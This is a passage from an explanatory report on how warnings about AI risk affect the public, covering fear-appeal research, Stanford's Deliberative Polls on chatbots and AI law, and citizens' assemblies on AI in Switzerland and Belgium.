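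In this model fatalism can be a cause or a result. Someone who already believes that nothing can stop AI has no response efficacy, so a warning can only distress him. Someone else may become fatalistic because a warning distressed her, and saying "nothing can be done" gives her the relief of not thinking about it.

The table shows four invented messages about the same imaginary bill.

| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
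|---|---|---|
| **High threat** | "AI could escape human control within a few years, and the companies won't stop." *Prediction: people control their fear. They avoid the subject, attack the speaker or give up.* | "AI could escape human control within a few years. This bill would let inspectors block unsafe systems. Your senator is undecided, and a call takes five minutes." *Prediction: people control the danger. More of them call.* |
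| **Low threat** | "AI makes silly mistakes, and there isn't much anyone can do about it." *Prediction: people ignore it.* | "AI makes silly mistakes. This bill would require inspections. Your senator is undecided, and a call takes five minutes." *Prediction: people agree that they could call, but few bother.* |

For most readers, Coxon's thread is close to the top left cell. The script that Engagious tested in August 2026, with its six measures, is nearer to the top right. The five explanations for The Argument's poll only partly fit the model. People who think extinction is far off perceive little threat, while fatalists and people who distrust institutions doubt that acting would help (low response efficacy). But the model has no obvious place for a voter who believes the warning and thinks action would help, but is more concerned about her mother's hospital care.

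The idea that people dismiss warnings to control their fear is also easy to misuse. A critic who calls Coxon's warning a marketing stunt might be doing this, or he might have looked at the evidence and found it thin, and his criticism would sound the same either way. A campaigner who attributes all such criticism to fear leaves no room for anyone to disagree with her because of the evidence.

### Evidence from health campaigns

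Researchers have argued about fear appeals for half a century, and so have the organisations that use them. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), pooled results from 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by *d* = 0.29.

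The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores differ. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, as the model predicts. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the stronger claim that a frightening message *without* such a statement backfires. They found no support for it and could identify no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This suggests that the top left message in the table would be less effective than the top right one but probably not harmful. These are average effects, however, so a particular fatalist could still react badly.

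Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were. Most of the research therefore shows which messages worked, but not whether they worked through the steps the model describes, from threat to fear to one of the two kinds of control. Two other results matter for AI. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, than when they asked for a repeated one. The studies also did not support terror management theory's predictions about messages that mention death, which weakens the theory as a reason for campaigners to avoid talking about extinction.

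A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two parts of efficacy. It pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

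This contradicts the usual advice that a message needs both kinds of statement, but the evidence is not conclusive, because only one study in the closer comparison varied them separately. If the result holds, a campaigner with room for only a few sentences should use them to explain why a law would reduce the danger, since "Your voice matters!" would add little.

Four out of five messages in this meta-analysis were about health. Across the 11 comparisons on environmental or social problems, the effect was only 0.06, so the average person who saw the message scored higher than 52% of the comparison group, when no effect would mean 50%. AI is more like these problems than like tetanus, because a tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, while one phone call about an AI bill does almost nothing unless thousands of other people call too.

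Even in health, changing what people think is easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

### Evidence from a climate experiment in 63 countries

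Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary text. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a task in which people searched screens of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid for a tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

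An intervention that aroused negative emotions raised willingness to share by 12.1%, by far the largest effect in the study. Other interventions had the largest effects on belief (2.3%) and policy support (2.6%). No intervention increased tree planting, which took more effort than sharing, and the one that aroused negative emotions appeared to reduce it.

That looks like fear control, but participants may have run out of patience, since the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent, five of the interventions increased planting, although some of the negative effects remained. An intervention on effective collective action, probably the closest of the 11 to an efficacy message, was not among the five.

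The study counts against the idea that telling people what they can achieve together will reliably get them to act, though it doesn't test Witte's model directly because it didn't test every combination of high and low threat with high and low efficacy. Vlasceanu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which presenting climate change as a problem for individuals to solve left people feeling helpless or suspecting that others would not do their share. Campaigners could make the same mistake with AI by telling people to use chatbots less.

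### Testing the model on AI

Research on AI itself has found that many people expect disaster but don't make it a political priority, that many want slow development but expect it to be fast, and that messages about jobs can change opinions without making people more willing to sign. Health and climate research suggests that warnings about AI would be more effective if they came with a workable action, and that warnings without one lead to avoidance, but this is only an inference. Engagious played both the threat and the measures to every August group, so its results can't show which of them mattered.

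A simple test would be to give each of the four messages in the table to a random group and count how many people then call a senator. The test would need to be large because so few people act. Suppose that 5% call after the message with high threat and high efficacy, and 3% call after each of the others, the same share that signed the petitions on jobs. Under the model, efficacy matters *more* when the threat is high, so researchers would have to test whether efficacy makes a bigger difference at high threat (5% minus 3%) than at low threat (3% minus 3%). For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, they would need about 2,600 people in each group, or some 10,500 altogether, slightly fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

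### Whether hope misrepresents the risk

Some people who warn about AI would object to adding efficacy to their message. If the danger is as grave as they think, a hopeful ending may seem like a lie to comfort the audience. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares as saying he thinks human extinction is "the most likely outcome".

Someone can believe that catastrophe is very likely and still believe that action could make it less likely. Take a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if companies race on and at 10% if governments stop them, and who sees a 20% chance that governments will. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. She can honestly say both that catastrophe is likely and that the overall risk would fall to 66% if campaigners raised the chance of a halt from 20% to 30%. A fatalist has to claim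 either that a halt would not lower the risk or that nobody can make one more likely, and neither claim follows from the 74% estimate.

Published estimates rarely separate the overall risk of catastrophe from the risk if somebody builds superintelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from around 20% for Elon Musk to 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If 99.99% is an overall forecast, all the ways of avoiding disaster have a combined chance of one in 10,000, so a halt must be either nearly impossible or nearly useless, but if it is the risk once somebody builds superintelligence, it is an argument for a halt. Listeners who hear only the number can't tell which he means. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said 10–20%, told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Someone who knows his own estimate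 is a gut feeling has no basis for telling the public that the matter is settled.

A warning that omits what could change the outcome can mislead people as badly as false optimism. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a New York Times essay, says that a warning meant to prevent a disaster tends to look like a prophecy of it. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who has warned about extinction for years, seems to have had this in mind when he named his campaign group Evitable. He told CNN that he was more optimistic than he could remember being in over 15 years of worry, because the public had begun to pay attention. He considered the danger no less serious than before, and still wanted to stop the development of more powerful systems as soon as possible.

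The objection does hold against baseless hope. A campaigner may be right to say that a bill would let inspectors block unsafe systems. But telling parents that the bill will keep their children safe would be false if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and parents who believed it might stop paying attention once the bill had passed. The campaigner can say instead that the bill would reduce one danger and leave others, and that it may fail. The therapist from North Carolina had doubts of that kind and went to Washington anyway. If the proposed action would achieve almost nothing, better wording won't help, and the campaigner has to find people something more useful to do.

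## Deliberative Polls on AI run by Stanford

Researchers run Deliberative Polls to find out what people would conclude for themselves if they had the time to learn about an issue. They survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced briefings, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes the aim as a picture of what the entire public would think "under good conditions".

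James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s and ran the first poll in Britain in 1994. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a 2019 poll that brought 523 Americans to Dallas. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after participants discussed the cost. These are the most dramatic of many results, and opinions about AI have moved much less.

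### How a poll works

A polling firm recruits a sample and surveys it before anyone has seen a briefing. The researchers then randomly assign the people willing to take part either to deliberate or to join a control group, which only answers that survey and a later one.

Those who deliberate receive a briefing with arguments for and against several proposals, which outside advisers check for accuracy and balance. They then join random groups of about ten. In the polls on AI, the groups met by video on a Stanford platform that moderates automatically. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) explains that speakers wait in a visible queue and get up to 45 seconds each, and that a group can vote to move on. The software also prompts people who haven't spoken and steps in when someone is rude. Democracy Technologies thought the software needed improvement but would probably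 last, partly because a small team can run such an event very cheaply.

Each group drafts and ranks questions, and a panel of experts who disagree answers them in a session that everyone attends. Group discussions and panels alternate, and participants take the survey again after the last panel. They don't have to reach agreement, and unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they don't write recommendations. The results are the changes in their individual answers.

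### Subtracting the control group

The control group in a Deliberative Poll shows how much people's answers would have changed without the event, which nobody could tell at the Harvard book talk.

Suppose that participants rate a proposal for compulsory safety inspections at 5.0 out of 10 before deliberating and 6.5 afterwards, while the control group goes from 5.2 to 5.6 over the same weeks. The participants rose by 1.5 points and the control group by 0.4. The estimated effect of deliberating is the difference between these changes:

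(6.5 − 5.0) − (5.6 − 5.2) = 1.1 points

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It accounts for the two groups starting at slightly different levels, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the event.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

On 28 and 29 October 2023, the lab ran a poll for Meta on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, with 1,108 more in control groups. Participants in each country deliberated separately on 38 proposals.

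The largest change in opinion that recurred in several countries concerned privacy. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), participants rated the proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed".

| Country | Participants before → after | Control group before → after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
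| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46 (could be chance) |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

Support among American participants fell by almost one point, but it also fell more than a third as much among people who answered the survey twice without deliberating. In Germany, the fall among people who didn't deliberate was about half as large as the fall among participants. The share of American participants who opposed the proposal still rose from 36% to 52%, partly because fewer people answered "don't know".

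Participants were much happier with a chatbot that remembers conversations if users know about it and can delete them. In Spain, support for this rose from 75% to 88%, and support for chatbots that are as humanlike as possible, provided the user is informed, rose from 46% to 62%.

Sometimes deliberation made people less strict. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to remind users with every answer that they were talking to a machine fell from 34% before the event to 19% afterwards. Many switched to occasional reminders or a single notice at registration, perhaps because someone pointed out that constant reminders would be tiresome.

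Chang and colleagues compared 36 ratings with those of a control group in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. So deliberation did change opinions, but on most proposals its effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The German results need particular caution. Before the event, German participants already differed significantly from their control group on 13 of the 36 ratings, far more than random assignment should produce. Five of the eight significant effects in Germany were on those 13 ratings, and in all five the difference between the groups then narrowed or reversed, which tends to happen anyway when two groups start apart by chance. The largest German effect, 1.01 points in favour of chatbots that rely on national organisations for information, came mostly from a fall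 in the control group's ratings. The Brazilian result on undisclosed use of past conversations doesn't have this problem, because participants started below the control group and moved further away.

Dropouts may have contributed to such imbalances. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people from its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in the event. Of those invited to deliberate, 39% did so, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who only complete surveys. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, sex and education, but this can't correct for an unusual interest in AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after its release, which seems high for the general public. *Artificial Intelligence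 in Deliberation* (2025) found that people who saw AI as risky were less willing to join a deliberation that AI helps to run, as it does on Stanford's platform, so the people most worried about AI may have been the least likely to come.

### Users and non-users

People who had used chatbots were generally more in favour of giving chatbots freedom than people who hadn't. The gaps were widest in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 points more supportive of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. After the event, most gaps were somewhat smaller, and in the United States both groups had changed their views. One exception was in Brazil, where non-users turned against chatbots that may give offensive answers to informed users, which produced the country's largest gap.

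Discussion may explain less of the narrowing than it seems to. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions generally moved closer together in the control groups too, which held no discussions. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points during the study. If the second comparison counted these people as users, its groups of users and non-users were not quite the same as those in the first.

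Goyal and colleagues looked instead at whether the order of participants, ranked by their ratings, changed. Suppose Ann rates a proposal 2, Ben 5 and Cara 8. If they later rate it 4, 5 and 6, Ann and Cara have moved towards the middle but the order is the same. If they rate it 5, 4 and 6, the average and spread are the same as in the first case, but Ann has overtaken Ben, so at least one of them has reconsidered. Kendall's τ measures how well the order is preserved. With no ties, it is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 3/3 = 1 in the first case and (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 in the second.

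On 93% of the questions in the chatbot forum, τ was lower among participants than in the control group. This suggests that participants did more than move towards the middle. But τ would also have fallen if participants had been tired and answered carelessly, so it can't show on its own that they had thought harder.

At another Stanford event, in 2021, 617 people discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups. The transcripts give some idea of what changes people's minds. A group's support for a proposal tended to rise when more of its members spoke in favour of it, especially if they gave reasons or examples. New information had no comparable effect. This could mean that people respond to good arguments, but some may have been following the majority, since even silent members tended to move with their group.

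### A poll on Colorado's AI law

In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covered the proposals in a Colorado act on AI systems that make predictions and help decide, for example, who gets a job, a flat or medical treatment. According to a policy brief by the think tank FPF, the act would give people turned down by such a system a statement of reasons, a chance to correct errors and, if feasible, an appeal to a human. The participants also discussed what the law should require of companies that build or use these systems.

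The poll had 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. The Colorado sample is very small for this method. In the Meta forum, the standard deviation of individual changes seems to have been roughly 3 points on the ten-point scale. If it was the same here, the margin of error for a difference in differences in Colorado would be 1.96 × 3 × √(1/52 + 1/67), or about 1.1 points. Only one of the 144 comparisons in the Meta forum, the Brazilian one on past conversations, was larger than that. For the national sample the margin would be about 0.5 points, which is small enough to detect the stronger effects. So a legislator could learn from the poll roughly what informed Americans think of the act, but much less about the views of informed Coloradans, to whom it would apply.

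In the same month that the poll's sample of citizens weighed the act, Governor Jared Polis assembled a group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts to rework it in private. The group unanimously agreed on a plan in March 2026, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). In May, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a much narrower law that mainly requires disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). On the measures of legitimacy introduced earlier, the citizens' discussion had the stronger claim on input and openness, but the experts had more influence with the governor.

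### The Industry-Wide Forum

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents that book, buy or send things on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft backed the poll. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

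The announcement gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell whether participants arrived with these views or formed them during the event. They also cannot tell whether "caution about high-stakes uses" describes 55% of participants or 95%, which would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent move money without asking.

### Do people become more optimistic about AI?

In the chatbot forum, the share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, calls the shift especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI and takes it as a sign of the value of informed discussion. A third Meta forum was held in October 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative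 Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports large increases in the share with a positive view in several of those countries.

Chang and colleagues published the rises in optimism without subtracting the control group's change, which weakens these results as evidence for the deficit model. In the United States, optimism rose by 4.6 points. If the control group had become 2 points more positive over the same weeks, only 2.6 points of that rise could be attributed to the event.

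Even if the whole rise is real, learning does not explain it very well. The surveys included five factual questions about chatbots, so we can compare how much participants in each country learned with how much their opinions changed.

| Country | Average rise in correct answers (points) | "AI has a positive impact", before → after | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.7 | 77.6% → 81.7% | 4.1 |
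| Germany | 11.4 | 56.4% → 61.0% | 4.6 |
| Spain | 9.5 | 65.8% → 74.6% | 8.8 |
| United States | 9.5 | 49.8% → 54.4% | 4.6 |

Germans learned three times as much as Brazilians, but both groups became more positive about AI by almost the same amount. Spaniards and Americans learned the same amount, but optimism rose nearly twice as much in Spain. Four countries are too few to settle whether learning more makes people more positive, and Brazilians had less room to become more positive. A better test would be whether the *individuals* who learned most also changed most. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, Arnesen, Tai and Serban set out to compare the shift by age, sex, education and income, which would at least show whose optimism rose.

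Even after the weekend, participants also knew fairly little about AI. Half of the Americans could not say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (make things up), and three-quarters did not know what data language models learn from.

Some participants may have become more positive about AI because they tried a chatbot and found it useful, regardless of what the experts told them. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% around the 2024 forum. People who try a chatbot learn about current products but very little about where the technology is heading.

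The briefings gave arguments on both sides and do not look like propaganda. Of the survey's eight general statements about chatbots, five were critical. Participants also became more aware of some problems. Agreement that chatbots copy the biases in their training data rose by about 11 points in Spain and 12 in the United States.

The narrow questions more likely explain the optimism. Participants spent a weekend on problems like undisclosed data use or misleading friendliness, and each problem came with a remedy a company could build, such as a notice, a consent button or a way to delete the record. After two days of this, AI may well look manageable. Nobody asked them what should happen if developers can't control a system, or whether anyone should build more powerful ones. Soares's audience at Harvard spent an hour on those questions and became more worried. Each group moved in the direction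 its subject would suggest, so neither result shows what informed people think about AI as a whole.

Researchers could test whether the agenda affects participants' optimism about AI by randomly assigning some to discuss chatbot design, others loss of control, and the rest both, then asking everyone the same general question. If optimism rose only in the first group, the agenda would be the cause.

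People can become more optimistic about AI and still support rules for it. After the event, participants in the chatbot forum viewed AI more favourably but were stricter about undisclosed use of their conversations. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, among Americans surveyed, majorities in both parties favoured five proposals for regulating AI, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

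### Who pays and who sets the agenda

Meta sells the kind of products participants were judging, and it chose the four countries where the chatbot forum was held. The main safeguard was outside vetting. An advisory committee checked the briefings and supplied many of the experts, and Stanford analysed the results. The vetters for the Industry-Wide Forum included academics in India and two non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. They would risk their reputations by approving a misleading text.

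There is some evidence that the safeguard works. Participants turned against the undisclosed use of their conversations, a result that a company profiting from personal data is unlikely to have wanted. Seismic and Engagious did not report outside vetting of this kind for their message tests.

But the vetting committee could only correct the material it was given. It could make sure that the case against humanlike chatbots was fair, although the whole agenda assumed that companies would go on releasing chatbots. Participants could restrict a product, for example by limiting it to "friendly companionship", which more than 70% in every country supported, but none of the proposals would have let them reject it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*, a later forum for Meta with 550 people in the United States and India, was likewise about the terms on which people would use a new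 device.

The sponsor also decides what to do with the answers. Meta promises to report periodically how each forum has affected its decisions, which is more than many consultations offer, but it still makes every decision itself. When the results of the Industry-Wide Forum came out, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said they underscored the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas". She may be right, but a company that treats such results only as confirmation of its plans has no reason to change them.

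Aviv Ovadya, who has long advocated such forums and saw Meta's process from the inside, called it a valuable proof of concept in a *WIRED* article that The Living Library excerpted. He added that to be truly democratic, the process would have to be more public and give participants more power. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines similar projects that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

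Siu, who helps to run the polls, doesn't think they are enough either. Almost two years after the chatbot forum, she wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) that news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines were a reminder that a few people often decide in private how AI behaves. She argues that companies learn things from the public that their own teams miss, but that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and policymakers should give deliberation a regular place. She is surely right about the second point, because a company can stop holding forums whenever acting on the answers becomes expensive, and the participants would have no way to object.

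### A poll on artificial general intelligence

All these polls concerned products that people could already use or would soon be able to buy, and laws about present systems. More ambitiously, Effective Altruism Forum member qfrerichs suggested in *Deliberative Polling* (February 2019) using Fishkin's method to find out what the public would think about artificial general intelligence (AGI) if people understood the subject. AGI means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

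The case rested partly on an ordinary survey in which around 40% of respondents, even after reading some information, had no opinion on AI development or neither supported nor opposed it. Respondents also ranked AI last among 15 global risks for both likelihood and impact. qfrerichs thought that this ignorance was rational, since nobody can study every possible catastrophe, but that people still had a stake in the outcome. AI researchers at a conference had also said they wanted to ask the public questions such as which responsibilities humans should never hand over to machines. A Deliberative Poll could answer these questions, start a wider debate and show the people who design AI systems what ordinary citizens value.

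The public has heard much more about AI since then, so the argument from ignorance is weaker, though people who have seen Coxon's post may not have heard the replies to it. The briefing would be much harder to write than one on chatbots. Giving equal space to "AI will probably kill everyone" and "this is science fiction" would obscure the views of the many researchers who put the risk somewhere in between. Advisers who disagree that widely might never approve the same draft. Participants would also have less to go on, because they couldn't check an expert's claims about superintelligence by trying it themselves, as they can with a chatbot.

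The organisers could avoid part of this problem by asking about values, such as how to weigh safety against delays to medicines, or about who should have the power to order a halt. Participants could answer these questions without first deciding whether Hubinger's 10% is correct.

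## Citizens' assemblies on AI in Switzerland and Belgium

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals, whereas participants in a Deliberative Poll rate other people's, so assembly members ought to have more control over the agenda. But the organisers choose the question, the timetable and most of the speakers beforehand, and those choices can determine much of the outcome.

Most assemblies follow the same steps. A government, parliament or university chooses a question and usually hires an outside organisation to run the assembly. The organisers write to thousands of random addresses and select the members by lottery from the people who volunteer. The members learn about the subject from experts and written material, discuss it in small groups, draft recommendations and vote on them as a full group. Facilitators lead the discussions and are supposed to stay neutral and help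 everyone speak. The members then present their recommendations to whoever commissioned the assembly. People often call a group of about 20 a citizens' jury, but it works in much the same way.

### The Swiss assembly, from invitation to vote

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with researchers from the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such events, designed and ran it. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over. The organisers sent each person a letter inviting them to fill in an online questionnaire and say whether they would attend.

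Only 734 people answered. EPFL AI Center attributes this to a short deadline and a technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI. Of these respondents, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative. Seventy percent wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Universities were trusted to develop AI responsibly by 57%, but technology companies such as Google and OpenAI by only 10%. The most common worry was malicious use, such as hacking (81%), followed by the difficulty of telling real information from AI-generated content (77%). More people worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable (63%) than about job losses (59%).

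Of the 734 respondents, 177 were willing and able to come for all four days. These volunteers were better educated than the rest and less often on the political right, so the organisers used a weighted lottery, which gives people from under-represented groups a higher chance of selection. About 87 volunteers had a degree and 90 did not. The final group of 40 had 15 graduates and 25 others, so a volunteer's chance of a seat was roughly 17% with a degree and 28% without one.

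Weighting can't include people who didn't respond to the invitation letter. The organisers balanced the group by age, sex, education, canton and political leaning, but not by opinion of AI, although they had asked all the volunteers for it. If people who liked AI were more likely to volunteer, the group could have matched the population on those traits and still been more favourable to AI.

The assembly met over two weekends. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor and co-director of the AI Center, explained AI's history, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, which promotes technological expertise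 in Swiss politics, spoke and took questions from participants. Small groups then described the problems they thought most important, and after a vote on preferences the assembly had eight clusters of issues.

Two weeks later the participants reduced the eight issues to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five working groups took one issue each and agreed on one or two objectives. On the last day they drafted proposals, some addressed to society and others to politicians. The plenary debated these, voted when it had to choose, and corrected the wording on a large screen.

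The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, though the final list has 19 numbered items. The proposals cover the role of the state, access and education, work, the origin of content, and responsible use. Participants asked politicians to "create a new federal office for AI and new technologies" and to "tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". These quotations are translated from the French text, the only version participants approved. Participants also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person.

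### How a worry about fakes became a label

Outsiders can follow a proposal through its stages but don't know who argued for what, because the groups agreed to keep their discussions confidential. For example, fear of being unable to tell real content from fake was already strong in the survey. In the assembly it became the fourth issue, guaranteeing the origin of content and distinguishing human work from AI output.

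The working group's first objective was to "label human creation", rather than AI content, and its second was to strengthen copyright. By the end of the fourth day, the group had turned the first objective into a proposal for a label, perhaps called "Swiss valid ®", backed by proof of human creation and a tamper-proof digital signature. It also proposed that the federal government recognise the label and support its use in Switzerland and abroad.

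Labelling human work makes some sense, because honest authors have a reason to mark their work as genuine, while forgers won't label their fakes. But a digital signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, so a student could sign an essay that a chatbot wrote. The proposal also moved away from the original worry. It would help an illustrator sell her work, but it would do much less for a voter who sees a fake video of a politician, since most genuine videos would have no label either.

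A specialist could have pointed this out, but the expert hearings took place in the first weekend, before there were any proposals to check. The organisers of an earlier panel in Belgium had brought experts back at the end.

### The Belgian panel

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry commissioned a panel of 60 citizens on AI. Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) contains the panel's text and an account of the method. The organisers asked three central questions:

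- How did the panel view the further development of AI in Europe?
- What risks and opportunities did AI bring?
- What should European politicians and companies concentrate on over the next five years?

The organisers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies. They sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, because poorer people volunteer less often for such panels. Participants received €320, free childcare and interpretation between Dutch and French, and only three of the 60 dropped out. Only 10 of the 60 members, or about 17%, had at most a lower secondary education, below the organisers' target of 22%.

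On the first weekend, in February, participants watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence, then wrote down questions, which experts answered. In March they discussed themes they had picked themselves, among them work, education, climate, the media and Europe's place in the world. In April experts criticised the panel's draft, and the members then finished it and voted on it. Each of the nine key messages passed almost unanimously. The organisers published the objections, including one from a man who agreed with a message but abstained because he had hardly been able to join the debate.

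The organisers chose not to open with a lecture on AI and its challenges because they thought it would fix the terms of the discussion. Instead, they asked speakers to respond to what the citizens had raised. They also left out technical explanations of how AI works, since they believed citizens bring social and human expertise to a panel, not technological expertise.

A seven-member committee met four times to oversee the process, paying particular attention to ethical and social concerns. Its members included people from the European Commission, a Belgian university and Microsoft. The committee was also supposed to promote the panel in Belgium and abroad, which could have conflicted with any need to criticise it.

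The panel wanted AI to "help people without replacing them" and proposed taxing the profits companies make from it. It thought a few mostly non-European companies held too much power, and it wanted several European ones to grow instead. It also asked for the AI Act, the EU's new law on AI, to treat deepfakes as a high risk rather than a low one. But the EU had only just adopted the act, and politicians had finished negotiating it.

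### Attitudes before and after

The Belgian organisers gave participants the same questionnaire at the start and end. Participants rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
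| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The changes on trust and employment are too large to attribute to chance, even among 60 people. The organisers see them as confirmation that citizen panels transform attitudes. But they had no control group of the kind Stanford uses, so nobody knows how much other Belgians changed their minds that spring. The organisers also measured only attitudes and interest, not knowledge, so they can't tell whether people worried less because they understood AI better or because they had seen 15 demonstrations of useful AI.

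The result on employment is odd, because the same people wrote that AI might raise unemployment, cut pay and leave the state short of money for social security. Perhaps they thought governments could manage these risks, since they had just spent three weekends proposing how. A minister who read only the ratings would conclude that the panel had stopped worrying about jobs, which is the opposite of what the text alone would suggest.

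In Switzerland, 39 of the 40 participants filled in an exit survey, and on average they too reported a more favourable view of AI. This resembles the rise in optimism at Stanford's forum on chatbots, and the same explanation may apply, since all three groups mostly discussed present uses of AI and problems they could propose remedies for.

### Loss of control, extinction and very rapid change

Neither assembly's programme included a session on human extinction, and neither assembly made a recommendation about it. Both said that AI was developing too fast for politics to keep up. The Swiss participants called on the authorities to act without delay. The Belgians wanted governments to decide faster with the help of independent experts, and asked the EU to lead efforts towards global agreements.

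The Swiss organisers considered loss of control from the start, since they included it in their questionnaire. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI when asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing unemployment received 9.1% of all answers, and since respondents gave about 1.87 answers each, about 17% of them must have chosen it. Yet the assembly chose work, and not control, as one of its five issues.

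The participants do raise control in the preamble, where they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to decide by itself. They were mainly worried about people handing decisions over to a machine and coming to depend on it. A ban on automated loan decisions would help with that, but it would do nothing to stop a system from taking power nobody meant to give it, which is what Coxon and Hubinger fear.

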